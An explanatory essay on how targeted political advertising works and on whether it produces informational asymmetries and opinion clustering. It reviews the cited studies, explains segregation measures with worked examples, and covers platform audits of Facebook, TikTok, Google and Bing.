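# Targeted advertising, unequal information and opinion clustering on online platforms

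## What is claimed, and how targeted advertising works

Targeted advertising means showing a message only to people with certain characteristics, rather than to everyone who buys a newspaper or watches a channel. Online platforms such as Facebook, Google and X (formerly Twitter) can sell it on a large scale because they hold data about each user. A *feature* is a recorded or inferred fact about a user, such as age, location, interest or past behaviour, that is used to decide which messages the user sees. Shops use features to find buyers, employers use them to find applicants, and political parties use them to find voters. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, cited a forecast that online advertising would make up 28% of political marketing spending during the 2020 US presidential election, up from 20% in 2018 and 0.2% in 2010.

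Many writers believe that this way of distributing messages harms public debate. They argue that if each group sees different messages, one group will have relevant information that another lacks (*informational asymmetry*), and that people will then form groups whose members hold similar opinions, far from those of other groups (*opinion clustering*). Testing this claim requires knowing the steps that could link an advertiser's settings to opinion across a whole country, starting with how an advertisement reaches people.

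### From the advertiser's settings to a user's screen

In *Online Political Microtargeting* (*Utrecht Law Review*, 2018), Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues imagine a 20-year-old called Alice, who has no interest in politics but regularly checks her friends' updates on Facebook. There she sees a party's advertisement about university funding. According to Ali and colleagues' 2019 description of Facebook, that advertisement would have passed through two phases.

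The party's staff make the choices in the first phase, ad creation. They upload the picture or video, the text and the link, then describe the users they want, such as everybody aged 18 to 24 who lives near one of three universities. The *eligible audience* is all the users who fit this description, whether or not they ever see the advertisement. The staff also pick an objective, such as "Reach", to show the advertisement to as many users as possible, or "Traffic", to show it to the users most likely to click. Finally, they set a budget, either per day or for the whole life of the advertisement. They can try to control the bids as well, but this is hard without knowing how the auction works, so it is natural to set a budget and leave the bidding to Facebook. Facebook reviews the advertisement before it runs.

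The platform runs the second phase, *ad delivery*. When Alice opens Facebook, she is in the eligible audiences of many advertisers, and an automated auction picks the advertisement she sees. Her neighbour Ben, who is also 20 and just as eligible, may never see the party's advertisement, perhaps because Facebook predicts that he would scroll past it. The staff get a running report on delivery.

Suppose the eligible audience has 40,000 users, half of them women, and the budget runs out after 6,000 people have seen the advertisement, 62% of them women. The gap of 12 percentage points is an *audience skew*, a difference between the make-up of the people who saw the message and that of the eligible audience. Nobody on the party's staff asked for it. A researcher who studied only the settings would miss the skew, while one who knew only that 62% of the viewers were women could not tell whether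 the staff or the platform was responsible.

Staff choose the objective during ad creation, but it takes effect during delivery. Choosing "Traffic" amounts to telling the platform to favour some eligible users over others. Ali and colleagues point out that when a campaign describes its audience very broadly, the platform may have even more influence over who sees what, because it has more eligible users to choose from.

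### Kinds of targeting option

A *targeting option* is a setting that lets an advertiser include or exclude users according to their features. In 2019, Facebook's "detailed targeting" let advertisers choose from a menu of attributes. Some were demographic facts, and others were inferences, such as an interest in Donald Trump or Elizabeth Warren, or "Likely engagement with US political content (Conservative)". Facebook did not disclose how it made these inferences. Ali and colleagues thought it probably combined users' profiles, the pages they had "liked", their friends' attributes and their behaviour elsewhere on the web. Because the inferred labels are guesses, a researcher who uses them to sort people into liberals and conservatives may misclassify some of them.

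Advertisers can also supply their own data. A *custom audience* is a set of users matched to that data, which might be a list of supporters or of visitors to the advertiser's website. In 2019 Facebook accepted up to 15 kinds of personal data for matching, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. A platform can also use a custom audience to build a *lookalike audience* of other users it judges to be similar. Advertisements aimed at either kind of audience are called *list-targeted advertisements*. They are harder for outsiders to study than advertisements targeted from a menu of attributes, which outsiders can read, because only the advertiser and the platform have the list and only the platform knows how it judges similarity.

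Removing a sensitive attribute from the targeting options does not always protect the group concerned, because a permitted feature that correlates with membership of the group may serve as a *proxy* for it. Where people of different ethnic origins live in different districts, for example, advertisers can use postcodes to target by ethnicity.

*Microtargeting* means sending different messages to small groups chosen by several features at once. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues give a marketing company's example of fathers in Texas, aged 35 to 44, who visit websites for gun enthusiasts. Each added condition shrinks the audience. If one user in ten met each of four unrelated conditions, one in 10,000 would meet all four, or 2,000 people in a country with 20 million users. Real features overlap, so real audiences shrink less predictably, but journalists and opponents can easily miss a message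 sent to a few thousand people.

### Four links in the claim

The claim that targeting divides opinion contains four separate statements, each of which can be true or false:

1. Groups of users see different messages.
2. The groups therefore hold different information.
3. The difference in information changes individual people's opinions.
4. The changed opinions gather into clusters.

For example, in a town about to vote on a bypass, commuters might see an advertisement about the ten minutes a day it would save them, while residents of the old centre see one about its cost of 40 million euros. The first link holds because the two groups see different advertisements. But if the local newspaper prints both figures on its front page and everybody reads it, both groups know both figures, so the second link fails.

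Without the newspaper, commuters know about the time and residents know about the money, so the second link holds too. But the third link fails if both groups vote as they would have a month earlier because they made up their minds about traffic long ago. Opinions may also change without moving apart. Suppose both groups start at an average of 5 on a ten-point scale of support and everyone goes up by one point, the commuters because of the time saved and the residents because they had feared a higher cost. Both groups now average 6, so the distance between them is still zero.

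Opinion clusters can also form without targeted advertising. Commuters and residents could have held very different opinions before anyone bought an advertisement, because the traffic runs past the residents' windows. A researcher who finds two clusters therefore still has to find out what caused them.

Even the direction of the second link is open to dispute. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues see both promise and threat in microtargeting. Alice, who never watches the news, reads an advertisement about university funding and looks up the party, which narrows the gap between her and better-informed voters. Parties can also use targeting to address subjects that matter to small groups and that mass-media campaigns tend to leave out. But a party could mislead voters by presenting itself to each of them as a single-issue party, with a different issue each time. Alice would then know its plans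 for universities but not for pensions. The effect depends largely on whether the targeted message adds to what she would have learned anyway or replaces it.

### Where the idea came from

Market segmentation, the division of customers into groups that a seller approaches differently, is much older than the internet. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fairness in advertising, cites a 1978 article by Yoram Wind on segmentation research. At that time, sellers had to segment mostly by place and medium. A maker of fishing rods, for example, advertised in an angling magazine. Platforms added detailed profiles of individuals and the means to adjust a message quickly.

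American parties came to microtargeting through door-to-door canvassing. According to the political scientist Colin Bennett, quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, parties turned their voter databases into integrated systems, bought personal data from commercial brokers, analysed voters' connections on social media and passed data to local campaigners through mobile applications. The digital director of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign described microtargeting as the methods of ordinary commercials under fancier names.

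Another line of thought began with readers rather than sellers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about "information cocoons", and *Exposure diversity as a design principle* places that idea beside the *filter bubble*, the title of a 2011 book by the activist Eli Pariser. According to this theory, search engines and personalised feeds (posts that an algorithm selects and orders for each user) supply more of whatever a user has already clicked on, until opposing views drop out of sight. As openDemocracy's *How do we break filter bubble and design for democracy* describes the theory, people on different sides then come to feel that they live in separate realities.

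In 2013 a group of advisers to the European Union warned that such filtering could harm democracy. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (2016) reviewed the research on both the personalisation people choose for themselves and the personalisation algorithms apply without their consent. It found little empirical evidence at that time to justify the worry.

Pariser's theory needs some changes before it can be applied to advertising. Platforms design feeds to hold people's attention, and a feed can narrow what people see without anyone intending them to hold a particular view. In a political campaign, someone pays to show a particular view to a particular group. Evidence on whether feeds divide people therefore does not settle whether advertising does, or vice versa.

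Concerns about filter bubbles and targeted advertising came together in 2016. After the Brexit vote and Trump's election, openDemocracy suggested the filter bubble as one reason people on the losing sides had not seen the results coming. Attention also turned to the campaigns' methods. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica advertised that it held up to 5,000 data points on each of more than 230 million American voters and tried to infer their personalities. This claim about its data is not evidence that it persuaded voters. Ali and colleagues mention reports that the Trump campaign had aimed advertisements at young women and black voters to lower their turnout, and that Russian organisations had used the same advertising tools to interfere in the election.

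In October 2019 Twitter decided to ban political advertising. Ellen Weintraub, who chaired the US Federal Election Commission, argued instead for limits on narrow targeting, so that "a broad public can hear the speech and respond". Google soon announced limits of that kind. Both her proposal and Google's change restrict the targeting settings available to advertisers, but not ad delivery, in which the platform selects who in the eligible audience sees an ad. An ad with a broad eligible audience can therefore still reach a narrow one.

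### Ten works cited for the claim

By 2026 some scholars could state the claim as background knowledge. Quaresmini and colleagues write in their introduction that feature-based targeting and personalisation "can generate informational asymmetries and contribute to opinion clustering", as platforms steer users into more and more segmented environments, and they cite ten works in support. To support the claim directly, a work would have to compare the knowledge or opinions of people who received targeted messages with those of similar people who did not. Nine of the ten had other purposes. The tenth, by Amy Ross Arguedas and others, is a literature review on echo chambers, filter bubbles and polarisation, which can report such comparisons by other researchers but does not make one itself.

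Half of the ten papers measure polarisation. Soares, Recuero and Zago (2019), in *Asymmetric Polarization on Twitter and the 2018 Brazilian Presidential Elections*, analysed the networks in four sets of Twitter data and found that polarisation was uneven between the camps. They examined the influence of news outlets on the discussion, but not that of targeted advertising. Muñoz, Bellogín and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying polarization in online political discourse*, compared ways of measuring polarisation in posts from Spanish parties' official accounts around elections between 2011 and 2019, and proposed their own measure. Their introduction includes targeted messaging among the things that magnify divisions during a campaign. However, their data are the parties' posts, and parties may well attack each other harder as election day approaches whether or not anybody buys a targeted advertisement.

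Quaresmini and colleagues also cite a method for detecting division in three networks at once: who talks to whom, who uses the same phrases and who relies on the same sources. Its developers tried it on Twitter discussions of COVID-19 vaccines. It starts with users already labelled as belonging to opposed camps, so it cannot show how they came to be opposed.

*Together alone* (Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021) offers an index of polarisation and illustrates it on synthetic data, with no platform or advertisement involved. For the fourth link, it matters that the paper distinguishes two ways of defining the groups whose distance is measured. Researchers can define them by an outside characteristic such as ethnicity, or by the opinions themselves. A society may be deeply divided by opinion with hardly any difference between its ethnic groups. Advertisers sort people by features, and the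 resulting groups may not match the clusters of opinion.

The remaining work on measurement is an undergraduate project, *Using Machine Learning to Measure Political Polarization on Social Media* (Cagle, 2023). Cagle had people label Reddit discussion threads as polarised or not, and trained a classifier that agreed with the labels 75% to 80% of the time. The project found no strong sign that polarisation rose across Reddit as a whole between 2008 and 2023, although some individual forums did show a rise. If anything, this counts slightly against the idea of a general drift into clusters.

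Ribeiro, Henrique and colleagues (2018), in *Media Bias Monitor*, come closer to the first link. They measured the demographics of the Facebook audiences of more than 20,000 news outlets, including race, gender, age and income, and used imbalances in each audience to infer the outlet's bias. Their results show that outlets have different audiences, but don't separate the effect of readers' own choices from that of an algorithm. They also studied news rather than advertisements.

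In *Breaking the filter bubble* (2015), one of two works on the list that discuss remedies, Engin Bozdag and Jeroen van den Hoven review software meant to widen what people see. They present the problem itself as something critics have argued. They add that the tools serve the norms of only two models of democracy and neglect the others.

Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Polarization in Personalization*, present an algorithm that limits how one-sided a user's content can become, and test it on a collection of liberal and conservative news articles. They rely on earlier studies for the claim that personalisation polarises opinion, but they explain how it might narrow exposure. The explanation is set out in detail in an earlier version of the work, *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2018). Many platforms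 choose content by a "bandit" method, in which the platform shows an item, records whether the user clicks, and raises the probability of showing whatever gets the most clicks. Suppose that a reader clicks on 12% of liberal articles and 10% of conservative ones. Although the difference is only two points, the policy that gets the most clicks in the long run shows this reader only liberal articles. Celis and colleagues call it a hypothesis that this process produces completely one-sided feeds, and the calculation covers only what the reader is shown, not what the reader believes.

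The work furthest from the claim is by engineers at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou. Guo, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *LPFS*, want to predict clicks with fewer inputs. Industrial models for the purpose can have hundreds of "feature fields", and the method, Learnable Polarizing Feature Selection, finds out which of them a model can do without. It multiplies each input by a gate

g(x) = x² / (x² + ε),

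where the model adjusts x during training and ε is a small positive number. At x = 0 the gate is exactly zero. With ε = 0.0001, an x of only 0.1 already gives a gate of 0.99. The gates therefore end up either at zero or near one, and engineers can delete every input whose gate is zero without changing the model's predictions. "Polarizing" describes this split in the gates. The paper has a bearing on advertising, because platforms use click predictions when they decide what to show, but none on whether anyone's opinions cluster.

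Quaresmini and colleagues repeat the claim later in their paper with four citations. Two of them, the news-audience study and the three-network method, are already among the ten. Judging by their titles, the other two are a study of how software that recommends people to follow affects echo chambers and polarisation, and a systematic review of research on echo chambers. The introduction does cite studies of advertising, one sentence before the ten citations, but they support a different statement, that restricting targeting options does not fully remove discrimination. Audits of this kind compare who receives an advertisement, which is the first of the four links.

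## Measuring whether groups of users see different things

To test the first link, a researcher needs a record of who saw which messages and a way to measure how much exposure differed between groups. There are several kinds of records and measures, and the choice matters. Researchers looking at the same Facebook data have disagreed about whether the platform's algorithm moved liberals and conservatives further apart.

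### Where the records come from

Some platforms publish *ad libraries*, searchable archives of the political advertisements they have carried. Facebook's library shows each advertisement with the advertiser's name, ranges for the money spent and the number of times the advertisement appeared, and a breakdown of its viewers by age, gender and region. Researchers can find, for example, that 62% of an advertisement's viewers were women. But the library has no data on individual viewers, so researchers cannot use it to find out whether the people who saw a party's promise of lower taxes also saw its plans for paying for them. Information about the advertiser's settings is also often incomplete, which makes it hard to work out who was eligible to see the advertisement.

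Researchers follow individuals by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that copies each advertisement as it appears. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, and also collected Facebook's explanation of why each advertisement had reached that person. Researchers can then compare the advertisements shown to volunteers of different ages or ethnicities. However, few people volunteer, those who do may be unusual, and a desktop extension misses everything they see on their phones. It is also unclear what counts as seeing something. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, a 2024 web-tracking study of six countries, used two thresholds for a visit to a news site, 120 seconds and three seconds.

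Researchers can avoid the differences between volunteers by using automated test accounts, also called sock puppets. A program watches videos or types searches according to a script, and the researcher can make two accounts differ in a single respect, such as the party whose videos they watch on the first day. Apart from chance, that difference must cause any later difference in what the accounts receive. But the accounts only do what the researcher scripted, and real Democrats and Republicans may behave differently from the accounts.

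Only the platform has a record of what everybody saw. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election, with the cooperation of Facebook's parent company, Meta. Outsiders have to take part of such work on trust. Meta employees ran the analyses on the raw user data, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a newsletter from the research centre CITAP. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, as *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports.

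Researchers who have no record of what users saw sometimes count what they shared instead. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, treated 543 million retweets and quote tweets as a record of how people consumed information about the 2020 election. But someone who reads a liberal and a conservative newspaper and retweets only the liberal one would look in these data like someone who reads only the liberal one.

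### Three measures of separation

The *dissimilarity index* compares how two groups are spread over the available messages:

D = ½ Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the share of group A that saw message set i, bᵢ is the same share for group B, and Σ means the sum over all sets. Suppose 80% of group A and 30% of group B see message set 1, and the rest of each group see set 2. The shares differ by 0.5 for each set, so D = ½ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Half of group A would have to switch from set 1 to set 2 for the two groups' viewing to match. D is 0 when both groups see the same mix, and 1 when they have no message set in common.

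The *isolation index*, which the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro applied to news audiences in 2011, depends on who else sees the same messages. If pᵢ is the share of set i's viewers who belong to group A, then

I = Σ aᵢpᵢ − Σ bᵢpᵢ

If the two groups in the example have 1,000 members each, Set 1 has 800 viewers from A and 300 from B, so p₁ = 800/1,100, or 0.73. Set 2 has 200 from A and 700 from B, so p₂ = 200/900, or 0.22. The average member of A sees messages whose audience is 63% A, compared with 37% for the average member of B. The isolation index is therefore about 0.25, half of D, although both measures describe the same people and messages.

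Isolation also depends on group sizes. If B had 9,000 members instead of 1,000, with the same 30% and 70% split, D would still be 0.5 but the isolation index would fall to about 0.10, because whatever members of A saw, many members of B would see it too. An isolation index for a small ethnic minority therefore can't be compared directly with one for two parties of similar size.

As a formula, the audience skew of a single message is

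s = v − e

where v is a group's share of the people who saw the message and e is its share of the eligible audience. A positive s means that delivery favoured the group.

Chance can produce large values of the first two indices when there are many messages and few viewers. The volunteers in Ali and colleagues' 2023 panel saw 88,509 different advertisements a total of 165,556 times, or fewer than two views per advertisement. If an advertisement has only one viewer, its whole audience belongs to one group. If the researchers had split the volunteers into two groups at random and calculated D over individual advertisements, they could easily have got a value close to 1. One solution is to sort the advertisements into a few categories, as they did. Another is to shuffle the group labels many times and see how large the index gets by chance.

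### Who counts as a user

The 80% and 30% in the example describe people who saw one message set or the other. Most users of a platform may have seen neither. Suppose each group has 1,000 account holders, of whom 500 log in during the month and 100 fit the advertisers' settings. All of these 100 see one of the two sets, in the same proportions as before. Users who saw neither set count as alike, and the index shrinks as more of them come in:

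| Users counted | Number in each group | Dissimilarity index |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience | 100 | 0.50 |
| Active users | 500 | 0.10 |
| All account holders | 1,000 | 0.05 |

Both 0.50 and 0.05 are calculated correctly, so a critic of the campaign could quote the first and its manager the second. The figure for the eligible audience measures how the advertisers and the platform treated the people they targeted. One of the other figures is needed to judge how much the campaign could have divided the platform's users as a whole.

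The choice of baseline can determine whether a group appears over-represented or under-represented among the people who saw a single advertisement. For example, if 60% of those people were women, and women make up 50% of all account holders, 55% of active users and 65% of the eligible audience, then women are over-represented by ten points compared with all account holders and by five compared with active users. Compared with the eligible audience, they are under-represented by five points, an audience skew of −5, because the advertiser's settings favoured women and the platform's delivery then favoured men.

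Researchers also have to decide how to assign users to groups. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues used an internal Facebook classifier that scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and split the users at 0.5, so that everyone was either liberal or conservative. González-Bailón and colleagues, working in the same project, counted only users up to 0.35 as liberals and only those from 0.65 as conservatives. Leaving out the middle usually raises the measured separation. In an earlier study, Facebook's researchers rated news stories by the politics of the people who shared them, using only the 9% of American users who stated an affiliation on their profiles (Facebook, 2015). Those users were probably more interested in politics than the rest.

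### Advertisements in volunteers' browsers

Ali and colleagues enrolled 184 people in their panel, each for three months, between November 2021 and September 2022, and analysed the 132 who contributed at least 30 advertisements. The researchers and two trained students classified 32,587 of the advertisements by hand. Every month, participants were asked what they thought of some of the advertisements they had seen. They disliked about half of those classified as deceptive, as clickbait or as probably against Facebook's rules, and 44% of those on sensitive subjects such as loans or gambling, compared with 29% of ordinary advertisements. The researchers called all but the ordinary kind "problematic".

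The deceptive advertisements reached participants very unevenly. Just 36 participants accounted for 80% of views of these advertisements, while 60 accounted for the same share of views of ordinary ones. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 if one person gets everything, was 0.69 for deceptive advertisements and 0.48 for ordinary ones. This concentration among individuals doesn't show that different groups saw different advertisements, because the 36 participants could have come from every age group and background.

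The researchers therefore estimated how the share of problematic advertisements varied with each participant's characteristics. The share was 12% for white men born in 1980 or later without a college degree. Other things being equal, it was 5.1 percentage points higher for people born before 1980 and 6.4 points lower for women, largely because women saw fewer advertisements for financial products. Some of those products may have been useful, so a smaller share isn't always an advantage.

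The researchers tried to separate the platform's part from the advertisers' by looking at the 21% of advertisements whose buyers had left the settings at the default, which made all 267 million adult American users eligible. The advertisers' settings therefore can't explain differences between groups in this subset. The share of problematic advertisements was still 7.7 points higher for older participants and 5.9 points lower for women, which is good evidence that delivery contributes to the differences. But the researchers didn't know the advertisers' budgets, as they would have if they had bought the advertisements themselves.

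Ali and colleagues have weaker evidence for one of their more specific conclusions, that advertisers' targeting explains why Black participants saw 1.3 points more clickbait overall. They drew this conclusion because they found no significant difference among advertisements with default settings. But the estimated difference among those advertisements was 1.1 points, almost the same. It was not significant because the margin of error was wider, from −2 to 4 points. With 132 participants, a nonsignificant result often means that the sample was too small to detect a difference.

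The panel also has two gaps that matter for political advertising. The researchers set aside the 263 political advertisements in their sample, so their finding that groups see different advertisements applies only to commercial ones. About a quarter of all the advertisements used custom audiences, and Facebook gives outsiders no estimate of how large those audiences are.

### Political news, by outlet and by article

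González-Bailón and colleagues studied links to political news that Facebook users shared more than 100 times between September 2020 and January 2021. According to Iyer, the links led to about 640,000 pages (URLs) from 35,000 websites (domains). The researchers compared three audiences for each: the *potential* audience, who could have seen the link because a friend, Page or Group they were connected to had posted it; the *exposed* audience, in whose feeds it appeared; and the *engaged* audience, who clicked on it, commented, reacted or shared it.

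The isolation index by website was around 0.35 for the exposed audience, meaning that the websites the average conservative saw had audiences about 35 percentage points more conservative than those the average liberal saw. The index was higher for the exposed audience than for the potential audience, and higher still for the engaged audience, which suggested that the algorithm added to the separation users had created by choosing their friends and Pages. Links from Pages and Groups were more segregated than links from friends. In Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, David Lazer, one of the study's leaders, said this made sense because people keep friends they disagree with but choose Pages that match their views. He also said that 97% of the links that Meta's outside fact-checkers judged to be misinformation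 had a conservative audience.

The study covers only political news with a link, which made up 3.9% of the content that American adults saw on Facebook at the time. The researchers left out political statements, pictures and videos that had no link.

Solomon Messing, who had studied the same question while working at Facebook, soon disputed the part about the algorithm in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023). He pointed out that segregation rose between the potential and the exposed audience only when the researchers grouped all links to one website together. When they treated each article separately, the average rise disappeared. Messing argued for trusting the article-level results because a website such as YouTube carries both far-left and far-right material.

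A small example shows how the two results can differ. Suppose liberals' friends post ten links to a liberal newspaper and ten to liberal videos on YouTube, while conservatives' friends post ten links to a conservative newspaper and ten to conservative videos on YouTube. Counted by article, the groups have nothing in common, and the isolation index is 1. Counted by website, they share YouTube, and the index is 0.5. If the algorithm then drops every YouTube link, the index by website rises to 1. The index by article correctly stays at 1, because the groups already had nothing in common.

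Messing found small differences within the average. Ranking slightly increased the segregation of articles posted by friends and Pages and reduced that of articles posted in Groups. He also noted that the algorithms that recommend friends, Pages and Groups partly shape the potential audience. A comparison that starts from the potential audience therefore leaves out their influence. On this evidence, liberals and conservatives on Facebook clearly saw different political news in 2020, but feed ranking did little to widen the gap.

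Segregation was much higher when measured by article than by website. This was partly inevitable, because dividing messages more finely can never lower the dissimilarity or the isolation index. Counting by article separates people who read different articles on the same site, whereas counting by site groups them together. The size of the increase still depends on how people use news. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) describes how partisans pick out the stories that suit their side from many outlets and pass them on. An outlet can look moderate because half of its stories circulate among Democrats and the other half among Republicans, with hardly anybody reading both.

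Groups of users can also see different articles that express the same views. If two outlets print the same agency report, and Democrats read it in one and Republicans in the other, the groups are completely segregated even though they read identical content. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, therefore measured the content itself. They had experts rate several thousand articles from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing), trained a language model on the ratings and used it to score about a million articles that the leading American outlets had published in 2019. They then compared the average scores of the articles that liberals and conservatives clicked on.

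On a scale from −1 to +1, the difference was 0.16, or 89% of the distance between the average article in the *New York Times* and the average article from Fox News. When the researchers gave every article the average score of its outlet, the difference fell to 0.10. Unlike the isolation index, this difference could have been either larger or smaller with individual article scores, because readers might have chosen the articles in each outlet that suited them least. The larger difference with individual scores is therefore evidence that people read selectively within outlets, or that their feeds select for them.

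### Test accounts on TikTok, Google and Bing

Facebook users choose many of the accounts whose posts they see, while TikTok's "For You" feed gives users less choice. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited that feed for 27 weeks before the presidential election. Each week they set up 21 new accounts on separate phones, with locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. For a day, most of the accounts watched up to 400 videos from channels supporting one party. Three neutral accounts in Georgia skipped this stage. All 21 then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The researchers completed 323 of the 567 runs they started, which yielded 284,093 recommendations. Transcripts were available for 26% of the recommendations, and three language models classified the videos by majority vote.

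Both kinds of partisan account received more videos favourable to their own side than the neutral accounts did, so a day's viewing was enough for them to receive different political content. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content aligned with their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Most of this opposing content was critical of the account's own party. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, and Republican accounts saw anti-Republican ones at 5.8%. The rates for videos praising the other party were nearly equal, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

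The 11.5% is the difference in how one-sided the two camps' feeds were, and it doesn't measure how far apart the feeds were. If every Democratic account had seen only Democratic videos and every Republican account only Republican ones, the dissimilarity index would be 1, but this difference would be zero.

The asymmetry also does not prove that TikTok favoured the Republicans. Ibrahim and colleagues found that likes, comments, views and follower numbers could not account for it, but could not determine the mechanism. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels that the accounts watched on the first day belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels tended to belong to independent creators. This difference may have led TikTok to send the accounts into different communities, which could explain the asymmetry. The accounts were also new, and their supposed owners were all aged 22 to 24. TikTok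 might show different videos to an account with years of history.

Unlike feeds, search engines respond to what people ask for. Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, collected 305,901 results from Google and Bing between June and November 2024. Their automated agents searched from several American states for the names of Democratic and Republican candidates and for neutral phrases such as "elections united states". Roughly half of the news sources leaned left whatever the query, and between 15% and 35% leaned right. The balance varied with the query. In the monthly searches on Bing, an estimated 61.2% of news sources leaned left when the query was a Democratic candidate and 52.5% when it was a Republican one. The agent's location made a difference of only a few percentage points.

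How much Bing's results differ between Democratic and Republican voters depends on which candidates they search for. If Democrats searched only for Democratic candidates and Republicans only for Republican ones, the shares of left-leaning sources they saw would differ by 8.7 percentage points. But many people look up the candidate they oppose. If 60% of each group's searches were for its own party's candidates and 40% for the other party's, the difference would be 1.7 percentage points.

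Google's block of current news was less stable than its ordinary results. Its left-leaning share was 13.5 points higher for Democratic queries than for Republican ones on 3 November, and 17.8 points lower the next day. A researcher with data from only one of those days would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The audit cannot show whether the engines treat Democrats and Republicans differently when they type the same words, because the agents deleted their cookies after every query, so the engines had no history from which to infer their politics.

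### Why reviews of echo chambers disagree

Much of the research on separation is about *echo chambers*, and the findings depend heavily on how researchers define the term. In a 2022 literature review, Amy Ross Arguedas and colleagues defined it strictly, as a closed media space that amplifies the messages inside it and protects them from rebuttal. A person who reads mostly left-wing news but also watches the main television bulletin is not in such a space. The reviewers concluded that echo chambers in this sense are much rarer than people commonly assume. In British studies, an estimated 6% to 8% of the public were in partisan online news echo chambers. The reviewers also found that search engines and social media generally led people to slightly more varied news, the opposite of what filter bubble theory predicts.

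In a 2025 systematic review of 129 studies, Hartmann and colleagues examined why researchers disagree about echo chambers. Researchers who analysed networks of users and looked for connections between like-minded people tended to find echo chambers, while those who examined what content people encountered, or surveyed their whole media diet, tended not to. Both findings can be true of the same person, who may retweet only fellow socialists but still hear conservative ministers on the radio every morning.

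The choice of cut-off can also change whether most users or only a minority seem to be in an echo chamber. Iyer reports that most of the content American users saw on Facebook in 2020 came from like-minded sources, but that only 20.6% of users got more than three quarters of their content from such sources.

Lazer also suggested that earlier studies found little separation because most of them analysed visits to websites rather than what people saw on social media. Braghieri and colleagues' data only partly support this. In their browsing panel, news reading was only slightly more polarised when it began on social media than when people went straight to an outlet's homepage. But the differences among homepage visitors were almost entirely in which outlets they chose, while people coming from social media also read different kinds of articles within the same outlet. A study that scored only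 outlets would have missed the differences within them.

### Inferring opinions from exposure

The most common error in using these measurements is treating a difference in exposure as proof of a difference in opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues write that their audit measures the content users receive and cannot show whether it changes how they feel about the other party or what policies they want. Their test accounts had no opinions to change. Real users' opinions may have come before the exposure, as with the commuters and residents in the bypass example. Conservatives who follow conservative Pages will see more conservative news than liberals do, even if the news has never changed their minds.

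When researchers infer people's politics from the same behaviour they are studying, the link between exposure and opinion looks stronger than it is. Li and colleagues inferred ideology from the news sources people retweeted, so people on the left in their data share left-wing sources partly by definition. To avoid this, researchers need a separate source of information about people's politics. Braghieri and colleagues had to rely on Facebook's classification, which is based on the political Pages that users like, but they repeated the calculation with a browsing panel whose members' party registration they knew. The result was only 3% higher, so the classification probably did not create the gap.

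Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat similar exposure as a sign of similar opinion. Two neighbours who watch the same debate may each conclude that their own candidate won.

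## How advertisers' choices separate audiences

An advertiser's settings can separate two groups before the platform delivers any ads. How much they do so depends on the targeting option and how closely it matches the division between the groups, so a campaign can reach mostly Democrats without an option called "Democrat."

### How a proxy works

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, 300 of whom belong to an ethnic minority, and it stops letting advertisers select that minority directly. Advertisers can still select people interested in a certain television channel. If 60% of the minority and 10% of everyone else have this interest, the eligible audience contains 180 members of the minority and 70 other people. The minority makes up 30% of users but 72% of this audience.

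In general, if a group's share of all users is g, and a share p of the group and q of the others hold the interest, the group's share of the audience is

gp / (gp + (1 − g)q)

If the platform also removed the channel, advertisers might switch to a singer who interests 50% of the minority and 10% of the others, and their audience would still be 68% minority. On a platform with thousands of targeting options, removing the best proxy may lower the minority share of their audience by only a few percentage points.

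Excluding the 250 users who like the channel has the opposite effect. Only 120 of the remaining 750, or 16%, belong to the minority. Advertisers can also combine conditions. The table includes a second interest that, within each group, is as common as liking the channel and unrelated to it.

| Advertiser's setting | Eligible audience | Minority's share of it | Part of the minority included |
|---|---|---|---|
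| Everyone | 1,000 | 30% | 100% |
| Select one interest | 250 | 72% | 60% |
| Select people with both interests | 115 | 94% | 36% |
| Exclude one interest | 750 | 16% | 40% |
| Exclude people with either interest | 615 | 8% | 16% |

Selecting both interests gives an audience made up almost entirely of the minority but misses nearly two thirds of that group. Exclusion is more efficient for an advertiser who wants to keep a group out. The setting in the last row excludes 84% of the minority and still includes 81% of everyone else.

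If the advertiser shows one message to people who like the channel and another to all other users, 60% of minority users and 10% of non-minority users see the first message. The dissimilarity index is then 0.5, halfway to complete separation. The index would be the same if the advertiser only wanted to reach the channel's viewers and had not considered ethnicity.

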